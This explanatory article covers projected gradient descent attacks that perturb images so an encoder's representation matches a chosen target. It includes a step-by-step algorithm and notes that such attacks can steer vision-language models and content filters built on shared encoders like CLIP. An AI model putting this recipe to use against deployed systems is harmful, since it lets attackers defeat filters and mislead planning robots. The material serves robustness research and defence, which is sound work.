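# Projected gradient descent attacks that push an encoder's representation toward a chosen target

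## Background: encoders, representations and small changes to an input

Projected gradient descent (PGD) minimises a quantity in many small steps while staying within a fixed set of allowed points. Security researchers use it to find changes to an image that a person would not notice but that alter a machine-learning model's output. An encoder's output is a vector, a list of numbers that other software uses in place of the image. To attack an encoder, the attacker first chooses a target vector, often that of a different image, and then adjusts the original image until the encoder's output is close to the target.

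### Encoders and representations

An encoder is the part of a model that maps an input to a vector for later parts to use. That vector is the input's representation, also called an embedding, latent or feature. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder of LeWorldModel, a system that plans movements from camera images. The encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and returns 192 numbers, so the representation is 784 times shorter than the image. A user sets the system a task by supplying a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera frame into vectors, and no later step uses the pixels. A search procedure then looks for movements whose predicted result has a vector near that of the goal.

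This arrangement works only if nearby vectors represent similar inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out a problem with this assumption in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Computer-vision researchers were using the distance between two images' features to estimate how different the images look to a person, but a network could put two images that nobody could tell apart into completely different classes.

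Good encoders are expensive to train, so developers tend to reuse existing ones. Many vision-language models (programs that answer questions about pictures) use CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, and connect it to a language model through a small adapter. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined several such models and found that all of them used CLIP with its weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the encoder computes. Anyone who downloads the public copy of CLIP therefore has an exact copy of one component of each of those systems. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare an image on a known open model and use it against any system that relies on the same encoder. Here, "the same encoder" means one with the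 same weights. If a developer retrains the encoder, even briefly, it computes a somewhat different function, and the prepared image may or may not still work on it.

### Measuring a small change

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err that still looks to a human like a valid input. The perturbation is the difference between this input and the original. If $x$ is the original image, written as one long vector of colour values, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the model receives $x+\delta$.

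To say how large $\delta$ may be, one needs a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into a single size. Three are common in this field:

- The ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. It is also known as the max norm.
- The ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ1 norm, $\sum_i|\delta_i|$, is the total of all the changes.

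The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker allows in the chosen norm. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness level becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm thus lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 levels, about 3% of the range. All 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image may move at once. If they all move by the full 8 levels, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 12 and an ℓ1 norm of about 4,700. Compare this with turning one colour value of one pixel from 0 to full brightness: that change has size 1 in all three norms, so it is tiny by the ℓ1 and ℓ2 measures but about 32 times over an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A number for ε means little until one knows the norm, and also the scale. (The best-known picture in this literature,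 a panda that a network took for a gibbon, used ε = 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after that network's own conversion of pixel values. It is not quite 1/255, which would be 0.0039.)

None of these norms measures how visible a change is to a person. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to 16 levels or fewer in most of their experiments because they judged by eye that viewers would see such changes as slight noise, if at all. A change of 16 levels is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel. Every value in the perturbed image must also stay between 0 and 255, and must be a whole number if the attacker wants to save the image as an ordinary file.

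Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation, based on a weighted sum, of how small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect grows in proportion to $n$, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. For the image above and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about $4{,}700m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, their typical total effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, here about 388. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the reasoning to carry over. The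 success of the fast attack they derived from it supports their argument.

### Labels, representations and targets

Most early attacks were on classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Kurakin and colleagues found untargeted attacks uninteresting on ImageNet, a photo collection with many classes, because the network might only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which yields errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

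The same distinction applies to an encoder $E$, except that there is no list of labels any more, only a space of vectors. An untargeted attack pushes the representation away from its original value, that is, it looks for a permitted δ that makes

$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2$$

as large as possible. A targeted attack fixes a target representation $z^{*}$ and looks for a permitted δ that makes

$$\|E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2^2$$

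as small as possible. This is the harder task, since it is not enough to land far from the starting point; the representation has to arrive in one particular neighbourhood of a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual way to choose $z^{*}$ is to run the encoder on a second image, as in the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues. Bhosikar and colleagues do so for a task in which LeWorldModel must push a T-shaped block into place: they render the same scene with the block somewhere else and use the encoder's output for that scene as the target.

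A targeted attack on the representation gives the attacker control over software they have never seen. Let $h$ be everything after the encoder, so that the whole system computes $h(E(x))$. If $E(x+\delta)$ equals $E(x')$ for some other image $x'$, then $h(E(x+\delta))$ equals $h(E(x'))$, whatever $h$ is. A captioning program would describe $x'$, and a content filter would judge $x'$, without a separate attack on either. An untargeted attack gives less control, because later components receive a vector that does not match the image and will probably go wrong, but the attacker cannot choose how.

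The argument strictly holds only for an exact match, and PGD leaves a gap between the representation it reaches and the target. How much this gap matters depends on $h$, because one component may give the same answer for every vector near the target while another reacts to small differences. The argument also fails for any component that receives information about the image another way, such as through a second encoder. Many vision-language models pass the language model a vector for each small patch of the image, so an attacker who has matched only one summary vector has not matched what the language model receives. The share of the distance to the target that an attack closes is therefore evidence about the encoder, and whether the attack causes errors in the complete system needs a separate test.

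### What the attacker has access to

PGD needs a gradient to improve a perturbation step by step. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the quantity being optimised, and how steeply. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and regards such attacks mainly as a way to test it against the worst possible opponent. In research on image attacks, the term usually means only that the attacker can compute gradients through the model under attack.

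Encoder-only access lies between white-box access and no access: the attacker has the encoder's weights but not the rest of the system. Papers often call this "gray-box", although NIST uses that term for a whole range of partial knowledge. For vision-language models, *VEAttack* (2025) distinguishes a white-box attacker, who has the weights of the image encoder, adapter and language model, from an encoder-only attacker, who has only those of the image encoder. The encoder-only attacker cannot check what the complete system will do with the perturbed image, but the perturbation may work on more tasks. *PA-Attack* (2026) argues that a perturbation computed through an entire vision-language model tends to fit the one task it was made for, while one computed through the encoder carries over to other tasks because they all depend on the same visual representations. The paper proposes an encoder-only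 attack itself, so this argument favors its own method. The attack also needs less computation, since the attacker never has to run the language model, which is usually by far the largest part of the system.

An attacker without access to any weights has at most black-box access, which means submitting inputs to the system and seeing its answers. The attacker can estimate gradients from a great many of these answers, or attack a surrogate encoder that they own and hope the result also works on the hidden model, which researchers call transfer. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes attackers who know or guess that a model uses CLIP or a similar public encoder and assemble a set of surrogates to match. If the guess is exactly right, the attacker has encoder-only access.

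### Attacks on labels, 2013 to 2016

By 2004, people were deceiving linear spam filters with well-chosen words. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed how to attack non-linear classifiers as well, by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Whenever a step took the sample too far from the original, the algorithm moved it back to the boundary of the allowed region, much as PGD does. The main test was on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting them might break the file, so the ℓ1 distance from the original was the number of keywords added. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector, who trained a surrogate on 100 files and the detector's classifications of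 them, did only slightly worse. Neural networks looked much safer, but this was because their scores were so flat in places that the gradient nearly vanished and the attack stalled. Adding a term that drew the sample toward harmless files allowed the attack to progress again.

Independently in the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change in the ℓ2 norm that would make an image network return a label of their choosing, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network. Random noise was much less effective. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still received the right label about half the time, while adversarial digits with roughly one-sixteenth of that distortion never did. Some examples also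 fooled networks they were not made for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of digit classifiers. In a demonstration close to the setting of later encoder attacks, they trained a car detector on the features of a large network whose weights they left unchanged, and small perturbations made the detector miss cars.

Szegedy and colleagues relied on a slow general-purpose optimiser. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a single gradient. It computes how the network's error $J$ changes with each colour value and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

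$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big).$$

Because this one-step attack takes little computation, it made adversarial training practical, which means training a model on inputs that are attacked during training. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result covers only attacks by the same one-step method, and the model's remaining wrong predictions were still made with high confidence.

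A single step is crude because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step. In each round they computed the gradient, moved each colour value by one level, and clipped any value that fell outside the budget. They used 20 rounds for a budget of 16 levels. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the one-step method halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 classifier at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget had almost no further effect until it reached 32 levels. The repeated method, when aimed at the least likely class, caused errors on most of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with a fairly small budget. A large fraction of the adversarial images were still misclassified after being printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses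 in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers also call this repeated, clipped method PGD.

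## How the attack works, step by step

The repeated, clipped method that Kurakin and colleagues used on classifiers needs one change before it works on an encoder: the attacker replaces the classifier's error with the distance to a target representation. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

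Both conditions apply to each colour value separately. Value $i$ must lie between $x_i-\epsilon$ and $x_i+\epsilon$, and also between 0 and 1. The projection set, meaning all the images the attacker may use, is therefore a box with one dimension per colour value.

$E$ has to include any processing the software applies to the pixels before the network receives them, such as resizing or rescaling, because the attacker measures ε in the units of the original image. The encoder also has to run as it does in actual use. LeWorldModel's encoder, for example, has layers that compute differently during training, so Bhosikar and colleagues kept it in evaluation mode throughout.

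### The gradient

Write $r=E(x+\delta)-z^{*}$ for the error that remains, a vector with one entry per component of the representation. The loss, the quantity the attacker minimises, is $\sum_k r_k^2$. If colour value $j$ rises by a tiny amount $t$, component $k$ of the representation changes by about $J_{kj}t$, where $J_{kj}$ is the slope of component $k$ with respect to colour value $j$. The loss then changes by about $2\sum_k r_kJ_{kj}t$. Collecting the slopes in a matrix $J$, the encoder's Jacobian, gives the whole gradient at once:

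$$g=\nabla_\delta\|E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2^2=2J^{\top}\big(E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\big).$$

The gradient for one colour value is the sum of the errors in all the components, each weighted by how strongly the colour value affects that component. A colour value that mainly affects components already close to the target therefore has a small gradient, even if the encoder is very sensitive to it.

For LeWorldModel, $J$ would have 192 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 29 million entries. The attacker never has to write it out, because backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train networks, carries $r$ backward through the layers and produces $J^{\top}r$ directly. Each gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. $J$ changes with the image, so the attacker has to compute a new gradient after every step.

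An untargeted attack cannot start from the original image. The gradient of the squared distance from the original representation is $2J^{\top}\big(E(x+\delta)-E(x)\big)$, which is zero at $\delta=0$, so the attack would never move. Using the plain distance instead does not help, because it has a sharp point at $\delta=0$ and no gradient there. The usual remedy is to start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$. The encoder's output then differs from $E(x)$ by about $J\delta_0$, and the gradient is about $2J^{\top}J\delta_0$. Multiplying by $J^{\top}J$ strengthens the part of the perturbation to which the encoder is most sensitive, so the attack can begin moving the representation away from $E(x)$. A targeted attack rarely has this problem, because $E(x)-z^{*}$ is not zero at the start. It stalls only where no small change to the image would reduce the error to first order.

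### Why the step uses only the sign

Suppose the attacker may change each colour value by at most α in one step, and let $s$ be the vector of changes. For a small step, the loss changes by about $\sum_i g_is_i$. This is a weighted sum like the one in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with the gradient entries as weights, so the attacker does best to move every value by the full α against the sign of its entry:

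$$s=-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and it should reduce the loss by about $\alpha\sum_i|g_i|$. No other step within the limit has a larger predicted reduction. Chan (2020) derives the same rule for classifiers in a set of lecture slides. Under a limit on the ℓ2 norm, the best step would point along $-g$ itself, so that colour values with small gradients would hardly move. Under ℓ∞ there is no reason to hold them back, because once one value has moved by α, moving the others by α as well does not make the step any larger.

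Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) used one compromise between the two in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. To attack a face-recognition encoder, they divided the gradient by its largest entry. The most influential colour value then moves by one brightness level, and the others move by less, in proportion to their gradients. The predicted reduction is smaller than for a sign step with the same largest change, but the image as a whole changes less.

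Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient. The attacker can therefore minimise the squared distance, half of it, or the plain distance and get exactly the same sequence of images, because the three gradients point the same way. The step size α is also a fixed change in brightness, so a step of 1/255 moves each value by one level, whatever the encoder. The disadvantage is that the steps no longer shrink with the gradient near a minimum, so they can jump back and forth across the best point.

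### The full loop

The attacker chooses ε, the step size α and the step budget T beforehand, then proceeds as follows.

1. Random start. Add to each colour value a random amount between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call this image $x'$.
2. Forward pass. Compute $E(x')$, the error $r=E(x')-z^{*}$ and the loss $\|r\|_2^2$.
3. Record. If this is the lowest loss so far, save a copy of $x'$.
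4. Gradient. Compute $g=2J^{\top}r$ with a backward pass.
5. Step. Replace $x'$ by $x'-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
6. Projection. Move any colour value outside $[x_i-\epsilon,\ x_i+\epsilon]$ to the nearer end of that interval.
7. Pixel clipping. Replace any value below 0 by 0 and any value above 1 by 1.
8. Repeat. Go back to the forward pass until T steps are complete, then compute the loss of the last image as well.
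9. Rounding. Round the saved image to whole brightness levels and check its loss again.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applies the update in steps 4 to 7 to classifiers, but adds the sign of the gradient instead of subtracting it, to increase the error. With no random start, T = 1 and α = ε, the loop becomes the fast gradient sign method.

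A random start also lets the attacker run the loop several times and compare the results. This can help because gradient steps can end in a local minimum when there are better points elsewhere in the box. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took several handwritten digits and small photographs, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and continued until the error stopped growing. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but the final errors were close together, with no outliers, so one start was about as good as another. However, they measured a classifier's error, and distance to a target vector may behave differently, so an attacker who sees very different losses from a few restarts should run more.

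Projection normally means finding the nearest allowed point, which can be hard, but for a box it only requires clipping each value. Clipping first to the budget and then to the pixel range still gives the nearest point, because the original colour value lies inside both intervals. The name "projected gradient descent" doesn't always include both stages. Chan's version projects only onto the range from 0 to 1 and limits each step relative to the current image, so after ten steps the image may be ten step sizes away from the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use the name for clipping to the valid pixel range, and control the size of the perturbation in another way. They warn that clipping can work badly with momentum, where each update partly repeats earlier ones, because clipping changes the image without correcting the stored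 updates. Plain sign steps avoid this problem because they don't store earlier updates.

The loop saves the best image because the loss can rise from one step to the next. This takes almost no extra computation, since the forward pass already computes the loss.

Rounding can weaken the attack. If ε is a whole number of levels, a rounded image stays inside the box, because the edges of the box are whole levels too. But rounding can shift each value by up to half a level, which is an eighth of a budget of 4/255. These shifts have little to do with the gradient, so their effects mostly cancel, as with random noise. Carlini and Wagner, whose perturbations were very small, found that rounding made their attacks slightly worse. They fixed this by changing one pixel value at a time while keeping every value at a whole level, which always worked in their experiments. Bhosikar and colleagues round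 after 100 ordinary steps of ε/10 and then take 20 more steps of exactly one level. Rozsa and colleagues keep an unrounded copy of the image for computing the next step and test a rounded copy each time. An attacker who kept only the rounded copy would make no progress with steps smaller than half a level, because rounding would undo each one.

### A two-pixel example

Take an "image" with two values and an encoder that multiplies it by a fixed matrix:

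$$E(x)=Wx,\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(0.50,\,0.50),\qquad z^{*}=(1.7,\,0.1).$$

Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, with no random start. Both input values must then stay between 0.40 and 0.60. The Jacobian of this encoder is $W$ everywhere, so the gradient is $2W^{\top}r$. At the start, $E(x)=(1.5,0)$, the error is $r=(-0.2,-0.1)$, and the loss is $0.04+0.01=0.05$. The gradient is $(-1.0,-0.2)$, so the first input value affects the loss five times as strongly as the second. But the step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Both are negative, so the first step raises both input values by 0.04.

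| Steps taken | Image | Representation | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.50, 0.00) | 0.0500 | (−1.00, −0.20) |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.54) | (1.62, 0.00) | 0.0164 | (−0.52, 0.04) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.50) | (1.66, 0.08) | 0.0020 | (−0.20, −0.04) |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.54) | (1.74, 0.06) | 0.0032 | (0.08, 0.16) |
| 4 | (0.56, 0.50) | (1.62, 0.06) | 0.0080 | (−0.40, −0.08) |

The third step leads to (0.62, 0.54), which is outside the box, and projection moves it back to (0.60, 0.54). Solving $Wx'=z^{*}$ gives the exact answer, (0.60, 0.50), which lies on the edge of the box and has a loss of zero. PGD comes within 0.02 of it after two steps, then overshoots because the third step moves the second value by 0.04 even though it was already right. A fifth step would lead from (0.56, 0.50) back to (0.60, 0.54), and the loop would alternate between these two images indefinitely. An attacker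 who saves the best image keeps (0.58, 0.50). A smaller step size α would get closer. A single step of the full 0.1 leads to (0.60, 0.60), with a loss of 0.02, ten times the loss of the best PGD image.

The example also shows why it matters whether a reported distance is squared. The best image reduces the squared distance to the target by 96%, since $1-0.0020/0.05=0.96$, but the plain distance falls by only 80%, from about 0.224 to 0.045.

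The example is harder than a real attack in one respect. It has two values to adjust and two components to match, so only one image matches the target exactly. With LeWorldModel's encoder, the attacker can adjust far more values than there are components to match. If the encoder were linear near the image, many different perturbations would produce the target representation, and the attacker would only need a budget large enough to include one of them.

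### Which distance to minimise

Many systems compare representations by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The corresponding loss is the cosine distance,

$$1-\frac{E(x+\delta)\cdot z^{*}}{\|E(x+\delta)\|_2\,\|z^{*}\|_2},$$

which depends only on direction, whereas Euclidean distance also depends on length. In the two-pixel example, the image (0.54, 0.45) has the representation (1.53, 0.09), which points in exactly the same direction as the target (1.7, 0.1). Its cosine distance is zero, and the image needed a change of only 0.05. Its squared Euclidean distance from the target is still 0.029, more than half of what it was at the start.

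If the encoder scales all its outputs to length 1 and the target also has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both give identical sign steps. Otherwise, it makes sense to use the same measure as the software that uses the encoder's output. LeWorldModel's planner compares vectors by squared Euclidean distance, so an attack on it that matched only the direction could leave a large error. The two measures don't have to match, though. Rozsa and colleagues attacked one face-recognition system that used Euclidean distance and another that used cosine distance. They followed the gradient of the Euclidean distance in both cases and changed only the test for when to stop.

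If the later software uses a separate vector for each of $P$ patches, as many vision-language models do, the attacker has to match all of them. The natural loss is then

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|E_p(x+\delta)-z_p^{*}\|_2^2 .$$

If the encoder also averages the patch vectors into one pooled vector, matching every patch matches the pooled vector too. Matching only the pooled vector can leave the patches wrong, because errors in different patches can cancel in the average. Matching the patches is a much larger problem. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If each patch has a vector of 1,024 numbers, the attacker has 262,144 numbers to match and only 150,528 colour values to adjust. The pooled problem was easy because there were more values to adjust than to match. A few patches with very long vectors can also dominate a sum of squares, but averaging the cosine distances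 of the patches avoids that.

An attack can make the problem smaller by matching only part of the encoder's output. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) does this for networks that predict where people will look in a picture. The attacked layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly one feature is present at each place in the image. The method picks 32 evenly spaced maps and compares each with the same map for a second image. The loss doesn't include the other 992, so how closely they match the second image's maps depends on how strongly the maps are related to one another.

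### Where the target comes from

When the target comes from a second image, which can show anything, *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) calls that image the guide. The guide itself is a valid input that reaches the target exactly, but it is normally far outside the budget. The target also reflects the rest of the guide, including its background and lighting, so an attacker who only wants to change one object has to match all of that too.

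An edited scene, like the one with the moved block in the attack on LeWorldModel, gives a more selective target, but the edit has to be convincing. When Bhosikar and colleagues re-rendered a robot-arm scene without moving the arm, their software drew the floor pattern slightly out of place, and that error alone shifted the representation further than moving the arm would have. A target made from a re-rendered scene would mostly have encoded the floor, so they used real frames of the moved arm instead.

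With an encoder such as CLIP, the attacker does not need a target picture. CLIP also has a text encoder, and its developers trained the two encoders together so that a photograph and its caption get similar vectors. The attacker can therefore write a sentence and use its vector as $z^{*}$. However, the training only requires a picture to be nearer to its own caption than to other captions, and in practice image vectors and caption vectors tend to occupy separate regions of the space. Even an ordinary photograph of the subject stays some way from its caption. Checking whether the chosen caption is now the closest of many to the altered picture is therefore more informative than reporting how much of the distance the attack closed. A caption also supplies only one vector, in the space that the two encoders share, so it gives the attacker no targets for the separate patches.

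An attacker can also use the average of many images' representations as the target. Face-recognition systems often store a person as the average representation of several photographs, which reduces the influence of pose and lighting in any one of them. Rozsa and colleagues targeted averages built from up to 50 photographs of each person, and noted that an attacker could collect the photographs from the internet. There may be no image whose representation equals the average. For example, if an encoder gives every image a vector of length 1, the average of two vectors 60 degrees apart has a length of 0.87, so no input can match it exactly, though the attacker can still match its direction.

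Rozsa and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose any vector as the target, even one that doesn't come from a real image. The gradient still leads toward it, but the attacker can't be sure that any image would produce that vector, even with no limit on the perturbation.

### Other ways to solve the same problem

Sabour and colleagues minimised the same squared distance within the same kind of box, with a limit of 10 brightness levels in most experiments, but they used L-BFGS-B instead of PGD. L-BFGS-B is a general-purpose optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing, then chooses the direction and length of each step accordingly. It accepts an upper and a lower limit for every variable, so it can keep the image inside the box. In the two-pixel example, where the gradient changes in a perfectly regular way, it would find the exact answer instead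 of jumping around it. On a large network, it needs more computation per step than PGD because it may try several step lengths before accepting one. Rozsa and colleagues developed their own method partly because they thought L-BFGS-B took too much computation. PGD also makes it easy to attack hundreds of images at once, since every image is changed in steps of the same size.

The phrase "box-constrained L-BFGS" can mislead, because Szegedy and colleagues used it for a different problem. Their box contained only the requirement that colour values stay between 0 and 1. To keep the perturbation small, they added its size, multiplied by a constant $c$, to the quantity they minimised, and repeated the search for different values of $c$. This is a penalty method. For an encoder, one version of it is

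$$\min_\delta\ \|E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2^2+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

A penalty discourages large perturbations but does not rule them out. With $c=1$ in the two-pixel example, the solution is $\delta\approx(0.082,\,0.006)$, which happens to fit the budget of 0.1. If the target moves twice as far away, to (1.9, 0.2), and $c$ stays the same, the solution doubles to about (0.165, 0.012), and its first value is well over the budget. The best image inside the box is (0.60, 0.55), which reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.045. An attacker could find a larger $c$ that keeps this perturbation within 0.1, but would need a new search for every image.

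Penalty methods suit a different aim, finding the smallest perturbation that achieves a given effect. Carlini and Wagner did this for labels. They put the constant $c$ on the other term, so a larger $c$ gives more weight to producing the wrong label and less to keeping the perturbation small. On handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely produced the wrong label, while values above 1 always did but with larger perturbations than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest value that worked. When they compared variants of their method, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each and ran 10,000 steps per value. An attack on an encoder has no label to flip, so the attacker must first define success. In face recognition, the attacker can use the system's threshold for accepting a match. Rozsa and colleagues stopped when the distance fell below this threshold, which they had set so that one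 in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass.

A penalty on the ℓ∞ norm works poorly because the norm measures only the largest change to any colour value, which leaves the second largest free to grow. On the next step the second becomes the largest, and Carlini and Wagner found that the search soon did little more than alternate between the two. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it. PGD does not need this substitute because projection limits all the colour values at once.

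## What the number of steps, the step size and the projection set decide

A PGD attack on an encoder can end some distance from the target representation for two reasons. There may be no permitted image whose representation is closer, in which case only a larger budget ε or a different projection set will help. Or PGD may have missed a closer image, which depends on the step size α, the number of steps T and the quality of the gradients. The final distance is only an upper bound on the smallest possible distance, so it isn't enough on its own to determine which of these happened.

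### How far a budget reaches

The limit that ε sets has a simple formula if one treats the encoder as linear near the original image. A perturbation δ then changes the representation by $J\delta$. Choose a direction in the space of representations and write it as a vector $u$ of length 1. The representation moves along $u$ by

$$u^{\top}J\delta=\sum_i (J^{\top}u)_i\,\delta_i .$$

As with the sign step, the largest move comes from changing every value by the full ε:

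$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\,u^{\top}J\delta=\epsilon\,\|J^{\top}u\|_1 .$$

One backward pass gives $J^{\top}u$, so an attacker can compute this reach before taking any steps. Colour values close to 0 or 1 lower it because they have less room to move. Let $u$ point from $E(x)$ to the target, and let $D$ be the plain distance between them. The representation has to travel $D$ along $u$ to reach the target, so no attack within the budget can close more than a fraction $\epsilon\|J^{\top}u\|_1/D$ of that distance, however many steps it takes.

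The two-pixel encoder shows this if the target is further away, at $z^{*}=(2.1,\,0.3)$. The original image still has the representation (1.5, 0), so $D=\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.67$. The direction to the target is $u=(2,1)/\sqrt5$, which gives $W^{\top}u=(5,1)/\sqrt5$ and, with ε = 0.1, a reach of about 0.27. That is 40% of the distance. The best permitted image is (0.60, 0.60), a corner of the box, with the representation (1.8, 0). The squared distance there is 0.18 instead of 0.45, so the attack has closed 60% of the squared distance but only 37% of the plain distance. It falls just short of 40% because the representation also moves a little sideways. With steps of 0.04, PGD gets to this corner on the third step and stays there, so a thousand more steps would change nothing. A larger budget would:

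| ε | Best permitted image | Squared distance left | Squared distance closed | Plain distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.180 | 60% | 37% |
| 0.2 | (0.70, 0.55) | 0.045 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.3 | (0.80, 0.50) | 0 | 100% | 100% |

An attack that closes a share $s$ of the squared distance to the target closes $1-\sqrt{1-s}$ of the distance itself. For example, an attack that closes 99% of the squared distance leaves a tenth of the original distance.

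In a real encoder, the slopes change as the image changes, and the true reach depends on their average along the path from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The formula can therefore be very inaccurate at 8/255 or 16/255. Measurements at several budgets, such as those by Sabour and colleagues, are more reliable.

The formula is still useful for comparing an optimised perturbation with random noise. Suppose the entries of $J^{\top}u$ follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. Their average size is about $0.80\sigma$, so the optimised perturbation moves the representation by $0.80\,\epsilon n\sigma$ along $u$, where $n$ is the number of colour values. If the attacker instead adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each value, the typical move along $u$ is $\epsilon\sigma\sqrt{n/3}$. The optimised perturbation therefore moves the representation $\sqrt{6n/\pi}$ times as far as noise within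 the same budget, which is about 536 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and about 77 times for one of 32 by 32. A random start is harmless because it barely moves the representation in any particular direction.

### How many steps, and how large

Much of the standard advice about T and α comes from experiments that Mądry and colleagues ran on classifiers in 2017. They ran PGD 20 times from random starting points around the same image and plotted the loss after each step. The loss rose steadily, then levelled off after a few steps at similar values across runs. They also attacked two networks that they had trained on PGD examples, one for MNIST (handwritten digits) and one for CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes).

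| Network | ε | Step size | Steps | Starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 2 levels | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 2 levels | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The one-step attack left the CIFAR-10 network with 56.1% accuracy. Seven steps lowered it by six more points, and another 13 steps lowered it by a further four. On MNIST, extra starts lowered accuracy more than extra steps did, though 20 starts of 40 steps also took eight times as many steps in total as one run of 100. Restarts can lower accuracy even when all the runs end at similar losses, because an image counts as misclassified if any one run fools the network, and a small difference between runs is enough to do that when the image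 is close to the decision boundary.

Some of the gain from extra steps may come from plain distance. No colour value can move further than $T\alpha$ in total. Each value has an interval of width 2ε, which is 16 levels in the CIFAR-10 test, and seven steps of 2 levels cover only 14. A value that started at the wrong end could not get to the right one. When Mądry and colleagues tested many different budgets, they avoided this problem by using 100 steps and the rule

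$$\alpha=\frac{2.5\,\epsilon}{T}.$$

The total distance is then 2.5ε, which is ε/2 more than needed to cross the whole interval. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes 20 steps of ε/4 as consistent with common practice, and that setting allows a total distance of 5ε.

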